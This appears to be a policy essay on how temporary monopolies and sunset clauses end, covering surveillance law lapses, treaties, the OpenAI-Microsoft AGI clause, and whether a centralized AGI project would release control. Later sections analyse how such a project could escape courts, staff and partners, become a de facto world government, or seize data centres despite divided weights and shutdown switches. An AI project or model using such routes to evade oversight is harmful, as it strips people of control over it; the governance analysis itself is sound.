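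A temporary body can also survive by acquiring a purpose that has no natural end. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes how the Federal Energy Administration did this. The agency grew out of an office created in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and was supposed to regulate oil and gas for a couple of years until the crisis passed. By the time the embargo ended in 1974, politicians had adopted the broader goal of energy independence, which meant never being exposed to an embargo again. Congress extended the agency's life in 1976 and folded it into the new Department of Energy the following year.

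The original task had a recognizable end, since anyone could see whether Arab producers were selling oil, but the later goal of making the United States independent had no clear point at which it would be met.

### Sunset laws in the American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976. Under such laws, the legislature usually conducts a formal review of an agency before voting on whether to keep it. About three dozen states had adopted one by the early 1980s, and around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time. The agencies that closed were mostly small, such as boards that licensed minor occupations. Reviews of larger agencies more often led to changes in how they worked.

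Closing a large agency on schedule can be so harmful that nobody believes it will happen, and the deadline then becomes a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held up the renewal to press for other measures, including a law restricting which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, legislators renewed the board, and the toilet bill failed. Nobody had wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, so the deadline gave leverage to the politician most willing to risk it, in a dispute unrelated to the board.

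### Surveillance powers that expire

Surveillance powers are a harder test of end dates than licensing boards, because governments regard these powers as essential to security. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism and set an end date for some of them. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, also with an end date. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target.

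Congress has responded to these dates in three ways. It has let powers lapse, renewed them with changes, or simply renewed them.

| Powers and expiry date | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, end of 2005 | After two short extensions, made 14 of 16 provisions permanent and set new dates for the others | Renewal with changes |
| Patriot Act, May 2011 | Extended the remaining powers for four years | Routine renewal |
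| Patriot Act, June 2015 | Missed the date by a day, then renewed the powers with new limits | Brief lapse, then renewal with changes |
| Patriot Act, March 2020 | Failed to agree on a bill | Lapse |
| Section 702, end of 2012 | Extended it for five years | Routine renewal |
| Section 702, end of 2017 | After a short extension, renewed it for six years with modest changes | Renewal with changes |
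| Section 702, April 2024 | Renewed it for two years with extensive changes | Renewal with changes |
| Section 702, April 2026 | Extended it for ten days, then for 45 | Routine renewal |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Failed to agree on a bill | Lapse, with existing orders still in force |

The first row shows how a legislature can undo its own sunset clause. After an attack, Congress called the powers temporary, but less than five years later it removed the end date from most of them.

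The best-known provision that kept its end date was Section 215. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that it let investigators ask a secret court for "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard they had to meet. The government used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Most of the public learned of this only from Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, two years after Congress had renewed the power without changes. When the next end date arrived in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection. The end date gave critics a chance to challenge the power, but they could make little use of it until the leak showed how the government was using Section 215.

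In 2020 the House passed another renewal with modest reforms, but the two chambers never agreed on the same text, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The law was unusually clear about what would happen without a renewal. A Justice Department letter to two senators quotes the clause, under which the affected passages would again read "as they read on October 25, 2001", the day before the Patriot Act became law. But an exception let officials keep using the expired powers in investigations that had already begun.

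Section 702 is a clearer example of how renewal can bring limits. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress has made most of its changes to the law while renewing it. In 2024, Congress wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' messages. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new law cannot explain the whole drop, because the FBI had already adopted the rules itself, perhaps partly because it knew that a vote was coming.

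In the spring of 2026, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for another three years, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not pass the bill, and a day later Congress approved its second stopgap in ten days, which CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called "a regular ritual for the Hill". President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

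Collection continued the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any existing order in effect until it expires. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law authorizing the collection ended. After that, they would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

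Officials and legislators who want the power back are using those nine months to try to restore it. Even before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggesting an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected, and want any renewal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. Congress had not decided by early December.

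This kind of lapse happened before, in February 2008, when a 2007 law that Congress had passed for only six months expired. The surveillance court ruled that companies still had to obey orders issued under that law, and by July Congress had replaced it with Section 702, which lasted eighteen years. The 2026 lapse may turn out to be similar, and the government will lose very little unless the lapse outlasts the court's approval.

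### Two treaties with a time limit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community both had a fixed initial term, but they treated the end of it in opposite ways.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, five countries could keep nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and other countries without the bomb did not want to bind themselves forever to an unequal bargain. The compromise was a conference after twenty-five years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

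Ending the treaty at once was not on that list. The members could have chosen a single short extension and probably let the treaty expire afterwards, but they would have needed a majority for that too.

When the conference met in New York in 1995, the five nuclear powers still had their weapons. Indonesia and several other countries preferred a series of twenty-five-year periods, which would have let them keep asking what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. The United States and its allies lobbied for an indefinite extension and won enough support that no vote was needed. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a package of promises that South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own bombs, helped to design. The promises included regular reviews, a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and negotiations to stop production of bomb material.

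Governments finished a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the talks on bomb material have produced no treaty. The countries without weapons gave up a recurring chance to bargain in exchange for commitments they could not enforce. But many of them also wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last, because they feared that their neighbours would build the bomb if it weakened. They had little to gain by threatening to end it.

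The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community was to last fifty years from July 1952, and extending it would have required every member's consent. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the Community to put the industries behind their war efforts under common rules. Its High Authority could fine companies, block mergers and, in a crisis, limit production, though the Community did not own mines or steelworks.

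The treaty expired on schedule on 23 July 2002, but by then the date mattered little. In 1967 the members had merged the High Authority into the Commission that ran their wider common market, and in 2002 coal and steel came under the same European rules as other goods. The Community's remaining money went into a fund for coal and steel research.

A single government could have blocked an extension of the Coal and Steel Community, while a majority could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty forever over the objections of the rest. Letting one government block an extension is a much better way to end an institution on time. But the Community's end date couldn't stop Europe's governments from moving the functions they wanted to keep into another treaty, and they had fifty years to do it.

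### The clause that depended on AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" was deliberate, because Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI once OpenAI had built it. According to Data Center Dynamics, the clause reflected OpenAI's founding idea that large technology companies should not control AGI.

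Invoking the clause would have taken control from Microsoft and left it with OpenAI. The clause did not oblige OpenAI to share AGI with anyone, but it was still an exit condition for Microsoft.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording through OpenAI's public statements. The company's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes an aim reasonably well but is a poor contractual test, since people could argue for years about which work counts and what "most" means. According to OpenAI's website, the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI, which left the decision to a party that stood to gain from that finding.

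In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a confidential 2023 agreement had added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, though someone would still have had to judge how much a system was able to earn. The test also measured something other than AGI, since a company might earn $100 billion from products that fall well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn much less. It did protect Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems were able to generate enough profit to pay it in full.

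By then OpenAI had its own reason to drop the clause. Microsoft had invested around $13 billion, and OpenAI was discussing data centres that might cost at least $100 billion. Investors would hesitate to fund them if their rights could end when the technology became most valuable. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was considering removing the clause. Sam Altman said nobody had known at the start how much capital the company would need. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he told a conference.

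In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the clause to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This dealt with the original arrangement's worst weakness, because neither company could now settle the question alone. But the same agreement made the panel's decision less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision would mainly affect the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and the payments between the companies.

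On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI had never declared that it had achieved AGI, so the panel never had a claim to examine.

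The companies could remove the clause because nobody else was a party to it. OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but the public had no right to object when the two companies found the clause inconvenient. They removed it when both had strong reasons to want certainty, and long before either could have been sure who would win a dispute about AGI.

Microsoft eventually gave up its exclusive rights in a negotiated exchange. In return, it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue or risk losing its position to a declaration of AGI. The two companies replaced that event, which they might never have agreed on, with the calendar dates of 2030 and 2032.

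## Would a centralized AGI project face the same pressures to let go?

A centralized AGI project would probably face weaker pressure to give up control than most earlier monopolies did, especially if its lead grew. Those monopolies needed suppliers, partners, staff or customers, or answered to a court or legislature that could overrule them. A ban on outside AI development would weaken several of these pressures, and replacing the project's staff with AI would weaken others. Nobody knows whether the project's lead would grow. In late 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were a few months behind the best ones on sale, and that gap had shown no clear trend since 2024.

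### When would the holder keep its promise?

Suppose a project promises to release control on a set date. When the date arrives, let K be the value to the holder of keeping control, R the value to the holder of releasing it, and P the penalty that others can impose for refusing. A holder that follows its own interests will release control only if:

K < R + P

R is usually more than zero, because a holder that gives up control can still sell services and benefit from what others invent, and it no longer has to pay to keep them out. P might include lost supplies, sanctions, resignations or an enforceable court order. The promise matters only to the extent that breaking it harms the holder, and that harm is part of P.

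In the hypothetical example below, exclusive control is worth 5 units for each month of the project's lead over its nearest rival.

| | Lead | K | R | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the project makes the promise | 20 months | 100 | 40 | 30 | Would keep control (100 > 70) |
| On the date, if the lead has shrunk | 10 months | 50 | 40 | 30 | Releases control (50 < 70) |
| On the date, if the lead has grown | 60 months | 300 | 40 | 10 | Keeps control (300 > 50) |

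Without the penalty, a holder with a ten-month lead would rather keep control (50) than release it (40). With the penalty, it gives up control once its lead falls below 14 months, so a holder with a ten-month lead would release it.

The last row sets the penalty at only 10, on the assumption that a project five years ahead would need outsiders less. The penalty would have to exceed 260 to change the result.

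R might grow too, since sharing a more capable AI could create far more wealth. In the last row, it would have to exceed 290. That is conceivable if the holder mainly wants to be rich, but much less likely if it wants to stay ahead of its rivals, because sharing would give up that lead.

### Why others might not wait for the date

Rivals and partners can do the same calculation before they agree to anything. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that two states may fight even when each understands the other's motives perfectly. If one is about to become much stronger, it cannot bind itself not to use that strength in later bargaining. The other may attack while it still can, even if it does not fear a later attack, to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept.

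Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. A peaceful deal breaks down when the shift from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than the surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, fighting is the better choice for the declining side if:

Δ(1 − d) > d

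Here Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. Suppose, again for illustration, that a confrontation over AGI would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the project's chance of prevailing will rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the left side of the inequality is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is below 0.2, so a deal can survive. If the chance will rise from 50 to 90 per cent, the left side is 0.32, which is above 0.2, and the rival does better by acting now.

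If the same rise of 40 points came in four equal rounds, each round would stay below the threshold. So the speed of AI progress matters mainly relative to the speed of negotiation. Intelsat's members needed 27 months of talks to replace their interim terms. If AGI shifted the balance of power by 40 points in that time, the parties might get only one round.

Joining a centralized project could itself cause the shift. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the advantage to demand more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. A government that closed its own AI companies in return for a promise of later access would take a similar risk, because it would then be less able to hold the project to that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong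 forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has built it.

Economists have studied the same problem within countries. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) asks why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote when they could have offered them money. In its model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, and an elite under threat can promise to keep redistributing income. If threats are rare, the poor know the elite will stop once the threat passes, so it has to give them the vote instead. The promise is credible when threats are frequent, because the elite will soon need to buy peace again. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

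By this reasoning, a project that must buy new chips from abroad every year is easier to hold to a promise than one that needed foreign help only at its founding. The second project's partners would have to turn their early influence into lasting power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their later book on democracy, distinguish between de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force, and de jure power, which political institutions allocate. People whose de facto power is temporary want to convert it into de jure power.

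The conversion works in their model because they assume that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it. They defend this by arguing that excluding people would hurt the elite once political parties exist. The assumption is much less safe for an AGI project. If the project became far stronger than its partners, their votes would bind it only as long as ignoring them hurt the project.

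### Would the lead grow?

The case for a growing lead rests on AI's ability to do AI research. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build much better ones. They think the first project to build AGI could then become a world government in practice. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building the same thing. They call this speculative, and say it depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and how little the project needs outsiders. Such a project might still give power back, but "that would be the project's choice".

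If AI speeds up research, a leader's advantage could grow even if its rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the rival is always four months behind. At the ordinary pace of research, it lacks four months of progress. If automated researchers let the leader make five years of progress in four months, the rival briefly lacks five years of progress. It would catch up four months later if the leader did nothing, but the leader might use those months to permanently stop it from catching up.

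A centralized project's lead could shrink because ideas and software are hard to contain. In the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, as Hatz describes it, Soviet spies defeated the security at Los Alamos. Ord infers that even with security that strict, key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate and leave rival teams close behind. AI progress could also run into bottlenecks, as MacAskill and Hadshar themselves mention, and competitors would then soon catch up.

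A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies would, and more government help defending them. But Forethought expects it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Centralizing would therefore probably protect model weights better from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to.

Recent measurements don't settle the question. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models whose weights anyone can download lag behind models on public sale. The lag is the time since a model on public sale first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1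 130, Kimi K3 95, Amazon Ergo 175 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extrapolated the shrinking gap on another index from the same testing company and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka found a gap of three months. Dborin had not trusted the projection either, because when he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed just under five months.

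Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September, measured by the length of task that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's line is a reason not to rely on that.

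The gap in computing power is much wider. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia, and is unlikely to catch up by 2030 while American export controls last. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China's main advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme to expand its power supply, which could help narrow the gap.

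Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones despite having much less computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, credits smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and training models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and the American companies moved against all three, and Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six months. This is one commentator's estimate, made within weeks of the change, but it suggests that the size of the lead depends partly on what the leader allows. A centralized project could allow much less. For example, it could refuse to sell the models whose outputs its rivals now train on.

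Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models. He points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with internal models, so the true lead could be longer. A centralized project might release very little. Outsiders would then have no good way to know whether its lead was ten months or sixty, and could not tell how large a penalty they would need to threaten.

### Testing each pressure

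The table gives a rough judgment of how much each pressure from the earlier cases would affect a centralized AGI project. No past case tests these judgments directly, because no monopoly has been able to replace most of its workers with the technology it controlled.

| Pressure | If outside development were banned | If AI replaced the project's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | None at home, still present abroad | Harder for them to keep up |
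| Outside suppliers | Weaker, with one main buyer | Weaker if AI could make the supplies |
| Staff who can refuse | Weaker, with no rival employer | Almost none |
| Courts and legislatures | Same legal powers, fewer outside experts | Fewer witnesses, fewer people to carry out orders |
| Commercial demand | Strong for access, weak for entry | Weaker if the project needs few customers |

**Rivals.** A ban would remove domestic rivals but not foreign ones, which would have opposite effects on K. A Chinese model almost as good as the project's own would reduce what the project could earn from exclusive control, but it would also make American officials more anxious to keep the best models to themselves. Rivals are more likely to loosen a monopoly's control if customers can buy from them, as they could with enriched uranium but not with bombs, and if governments don't regard them as enemies.

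An American project would rely on the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and other countries for parts of the chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that countries outside a government-led project could demand its model weights by threatening to withhold essential chip-making components, or by threatening war. Suppliers would be in a similar position to Europe in the Intelsat talks, and theirs is one of the stronger pressures because the project would keep needing new chips. But a boycott would work slowly, since chips already in the data centres would keep running. A ban on outside development would also weaken the threat by leaving suppliers with few other customers for their best products.

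If the supplier countries joined the project, they would presumably give up this threat in return for votes. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a project run by several democracies, because each government could resist another that turned authoritarian. They assume a 20 per cent chance that any one leader has authoritarian impulses. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four had such impulses would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. That calculation treats the leaders as independent. But four governments that all gained by keeping everyone else out would share the same temptation, so the figure understates the risk that they would break a promise to let go.

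Staff can press a project to give up control by refusing to work on it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws on the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and a duty to use it. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. A threat to leave is strongest when the employer cannot replace the worker and a competitor would hire them. A ban on rival projects would eliminate the competitor, and AI that could do the research would make the worker replaceable. The atomic scientists also only got control transferred to a different holder, and they needed Congress to do that.

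**Courts and legislatures.** This pressure requires an authority that can overrule the monopoly holder, so its strength would depend heavily on the type of project. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and could step in. A national project would answer only to other parts of the same state, and no existing court could easily compel an international one.

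A ban would not change these legal powers, but it would leave fewer outside experts to tell the legislature about malpractice, and a legislature can act only on what it knows. Replacing the staff would weaken oversight further, because there would be fewer employees to testify or to carry out a judge's order to switch a system off. Forethought had seen no plan for checks and balances that seemed close to robust enough to stop a project from ignoring them once it became powerful.

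**Commercial demand.** Companies would want to use AGI. But the demand that opened reactors and satellites to newcomers came from companies that wanted to own them and already had some of the money and skill required. After several years of a ban, few such companies would exist. The remaining customers might be content with open access, which would let the project keep its monopoly on development.

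A project whose AI could run factories and laboratories might not need many customers either. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) considers a motive for sharing other than fear of revolution. People invest more when they trust that nobody will take the results, and elites gain from their effort. If AI supplied that effort instead, this motive would weaken, which would lower R.

These pressures are strongest in the early years, while the project still needs people, chips and money from outside. Most of them would have weakened by the time the project had to keep a promise to give up control.

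### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Much of this argument draws on the atomic programme, and many researchers think AI is too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these studies object that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, which is harder to detect than uranium, and private companies lead its development. It changes faster, and no event like Hiroshima has produced general agreement about its dangers.

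Private ownership and wide commercial use should make an AI monopoly harder to keep than the monopoly on the bomb was. The speed of AI makes written dates less useful. The most serious difference may be that an AI project could not as easily release the safe part of its technology and keep the rest. The American government could open reactors to private companies and keep the bomb to itself because they are separate machines, but a single AI model might do a company's accounts and also help someone attack a power grid.

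Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, makes a related objection. A nuclear weapon does damage when a government uses it, and in the United States only the president can order that. An AI model could do harm after its release, when many individuals use it maliciously. She quotes two writers who say the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog" to releasing such a model to the public. But she finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility, since the heads of a few companies now decide which models to release.

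Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Researchers have drawn from nuclear history a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, warnings about what fails, and evidence that serious people once considered very radical proposals. They can also learn from the differences, as when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify every use of the historical cases. The condition K < R + P applies to any self-interested holder, whatever it controls, and the cases can help identify which pressures to look for. But we can't use them to set the values of K, R and P for an AGI project. For example, the American government sold its rubber plants after about fourteen years, but this doesn't show that an AGI project would let go after a similar time.

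The objections to nuclear comparisons also don't apply to Intelsat and GPS. These cases are more encouraging, but they are limited as comparisons because letting go was fairly safe. Sharing a communications satellite endangered hardly anyone, and although the military worried about accurate GPS signals, it could jam them locally.

### Could a project let go too early?

The argument so far may be wrong to treat release as the good outcome and refusal as the bad one. Gibbons lists biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation among the harms that experts fear from advanced AI in the wrong hands. The more AI favours attackers over defenders, the more Forethought values keeping model weights secure. If the project holds a model that would let a small group cause a disaster, publishing the weights on the agreed date would make everyone less safe, even though the project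 would be keeping its promise.

The danger depends on what the project releases. Sharing votes with other governments doesn't give anyone new access to the model, although it might slow decisions in an emergency. With open access, the project can still watch for misuse and cut people off. With open entry, others may build systems that the project cannot supervise. Published weights are the hardest to take back, because anyone may have copied them. According to one study in Hatz's review, this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. A government could publish a bomb's design and still guard the uranium, but a model's weights are the working product.

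Waiting is also dangerous, because a project that delays for good reasons may grow so strong in the meantime that nobody can make it give up control. Letting go too early and waiting too long could both be permanent mistakes, and an advocate who considers only one of them will underestimate how hard it is to choose the right date.

An AGI project would also have strong reasons to exaggerate the danger of releasing its technology. The American government kept control of atomic information partly because some of it was dangerous, and outsiders could not check which parts were without seeing the secret information themselves. An AGI project could likewise argue that release is dangerous, honestly or not. Someone outside the project would need enough access to its models to know whether to believe that argument.

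## What exit and sunset terms could an AGI project adopt?

Published proposals for AGI projects give detailed plans for setting one up but include little on how its monopoly would end. Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 goes furthest, setting a date for replacing its terms, but it has no default if the members fail to agree on new ones. The earlier cases suggest that the monopoly should end unless its defenders win a vote to keep it. They also suggest that, while the project still needs people outside it, those people should be able to penalize it for refusing to give up the monopoly.

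### A date without a default

The draft would create an organization called "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would need the organization's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, and the organization would own whatever it built.

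The treaty is described as interim and requires "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2032, for example, the deadline would be 2037.

The draft does not specify who must propose the new terms, what they must contain, or what happens if the deadline passes without them. It also has no withdrawal clause. Intelsat's interim agreement was more demanding. It set dates for a report and a conference and listed minimum requirements. An AGI project that missed its deadline would presumably carry on as before, because nothing in the draft stops it. A member that wanted to leave could argue that its promise not to train large models had expired, and the draft has no provision that would settle the dispute.

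The deadline also depends on someone recognizing AGI, which the draft defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. An expert committee would decide "if necessary" when the project had reached that point. The draft doesn't list choosing this committee as a major decision, so it would apparently take only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

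| Shareholder | Share of equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15 | Yes |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10 | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23 | Countries only, not companies |

Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. Shareholders other than the United States would have at most 48 per cent, so they could not change the terms on their own.

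The United States might even be able to make major decisions alone. If non-voting shares aren't counted, its 52 points give it the required two-thirds as long as voting shares total no more than 78 points. The founders together hold 67, so the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries held more than 11 points of voting shares.

Forethought's summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits this rule and two other checks in the summary, shared shutdown switches and divided model weights. The omissions may be oversights, since Forethought published the note as work in progress, but these three provisions would limit the United States most.

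Forethought concedes that limiting the project to a small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control. It also expects Washington to be interested because the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". A government that joined for that reason would have little interest in a firm end date.

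In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to international projects because he thinks a new organization could take a long time to negotiate, would be untested, and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired staff from many countries.

### Divided weights and shared switches

In Forethought's summary, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller number learn nothing.

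Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives one point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and read off the secret. A member with only one point could draw a line from it to any height, so the point reveals nothing. To require six members, the designers would use a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine. The secret would probably be the key to the weights, which is much smaller than the weights.

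With this method, the United States would need five partners to unlock a model, and any four members could block it by refusing together. But the method mainly protects weights in storage. Someone has to unlock a model to run it, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A government that seized a running data centre might never need the other members' keys again, unless the chips could hide the weights from whoever operated them.

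The shutdown switches are meant to deter such a seizure. Leaders of every founding country would have access to them. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept this, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders owned half the chips, they could halve the project's computing power but not stop the project.

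Shared off switches may also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks to protect the models, and notes that this rules out a remote off switch. In her plan, even the president would have to send a shutdown order through a designated person inside the project. Foreign governments would therefore need either a network connection, which thieves might exploit, or their own officials in American data centres.

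### Plans that do not end the monopoly

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a US government project has much stronger terms for stopping work than for giving up control. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Before each stage, staff would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. She contrasts this with 1945, when four physicists advised the government's committee on atomic energy but could not bind it.

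A project that pauses still has its monopoly. Her board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to politicians, so it would have no say over whether the project gave up control. She wants leaders to plan an end-state, but warns that using a decisive lead peacefully "may prove impossible", in which case she says they should turn to diplomacy. She leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope.

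Bostrom doubts that a national project would remain under democratic control. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Truman learned of it after he became president. Even a well-run American project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere.

He would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes, so that foreigners could receive profits without gaining equal control. In his example, an ordinary share has one vote and a share reserved for key parties has 1,000. If one share in a hundred were reserved in this way, the key parties would cast about 91 per cent of the votes, so a small group could control a company whose profits were widely shared.

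Bostrom intends the model only for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and hopes it will be clearer by then what should come next. He sets no end date or exit condition. He accepts that rival powers might still build their own AGI and that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he thinks the realistic alternatives are worse in both respects.

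Bostrom's protections for the company would also make it harder to break up. Governments would promise not to nationalize it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. In the version with a single company, the US government could also agree not to enforce antitrust law while the company bought its competitors, so it might never face the kind of lawsuit that broke up AT&T. In his version with several companies, there would be no monopoly to end.

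### Keeping other developers close behind

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes this second approach much further. It recommends a course of action called Plan A, presented as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI". He expects other developers to catch up naturally if research is public and nobody races ahead, so no leader would have to hand anything over later.

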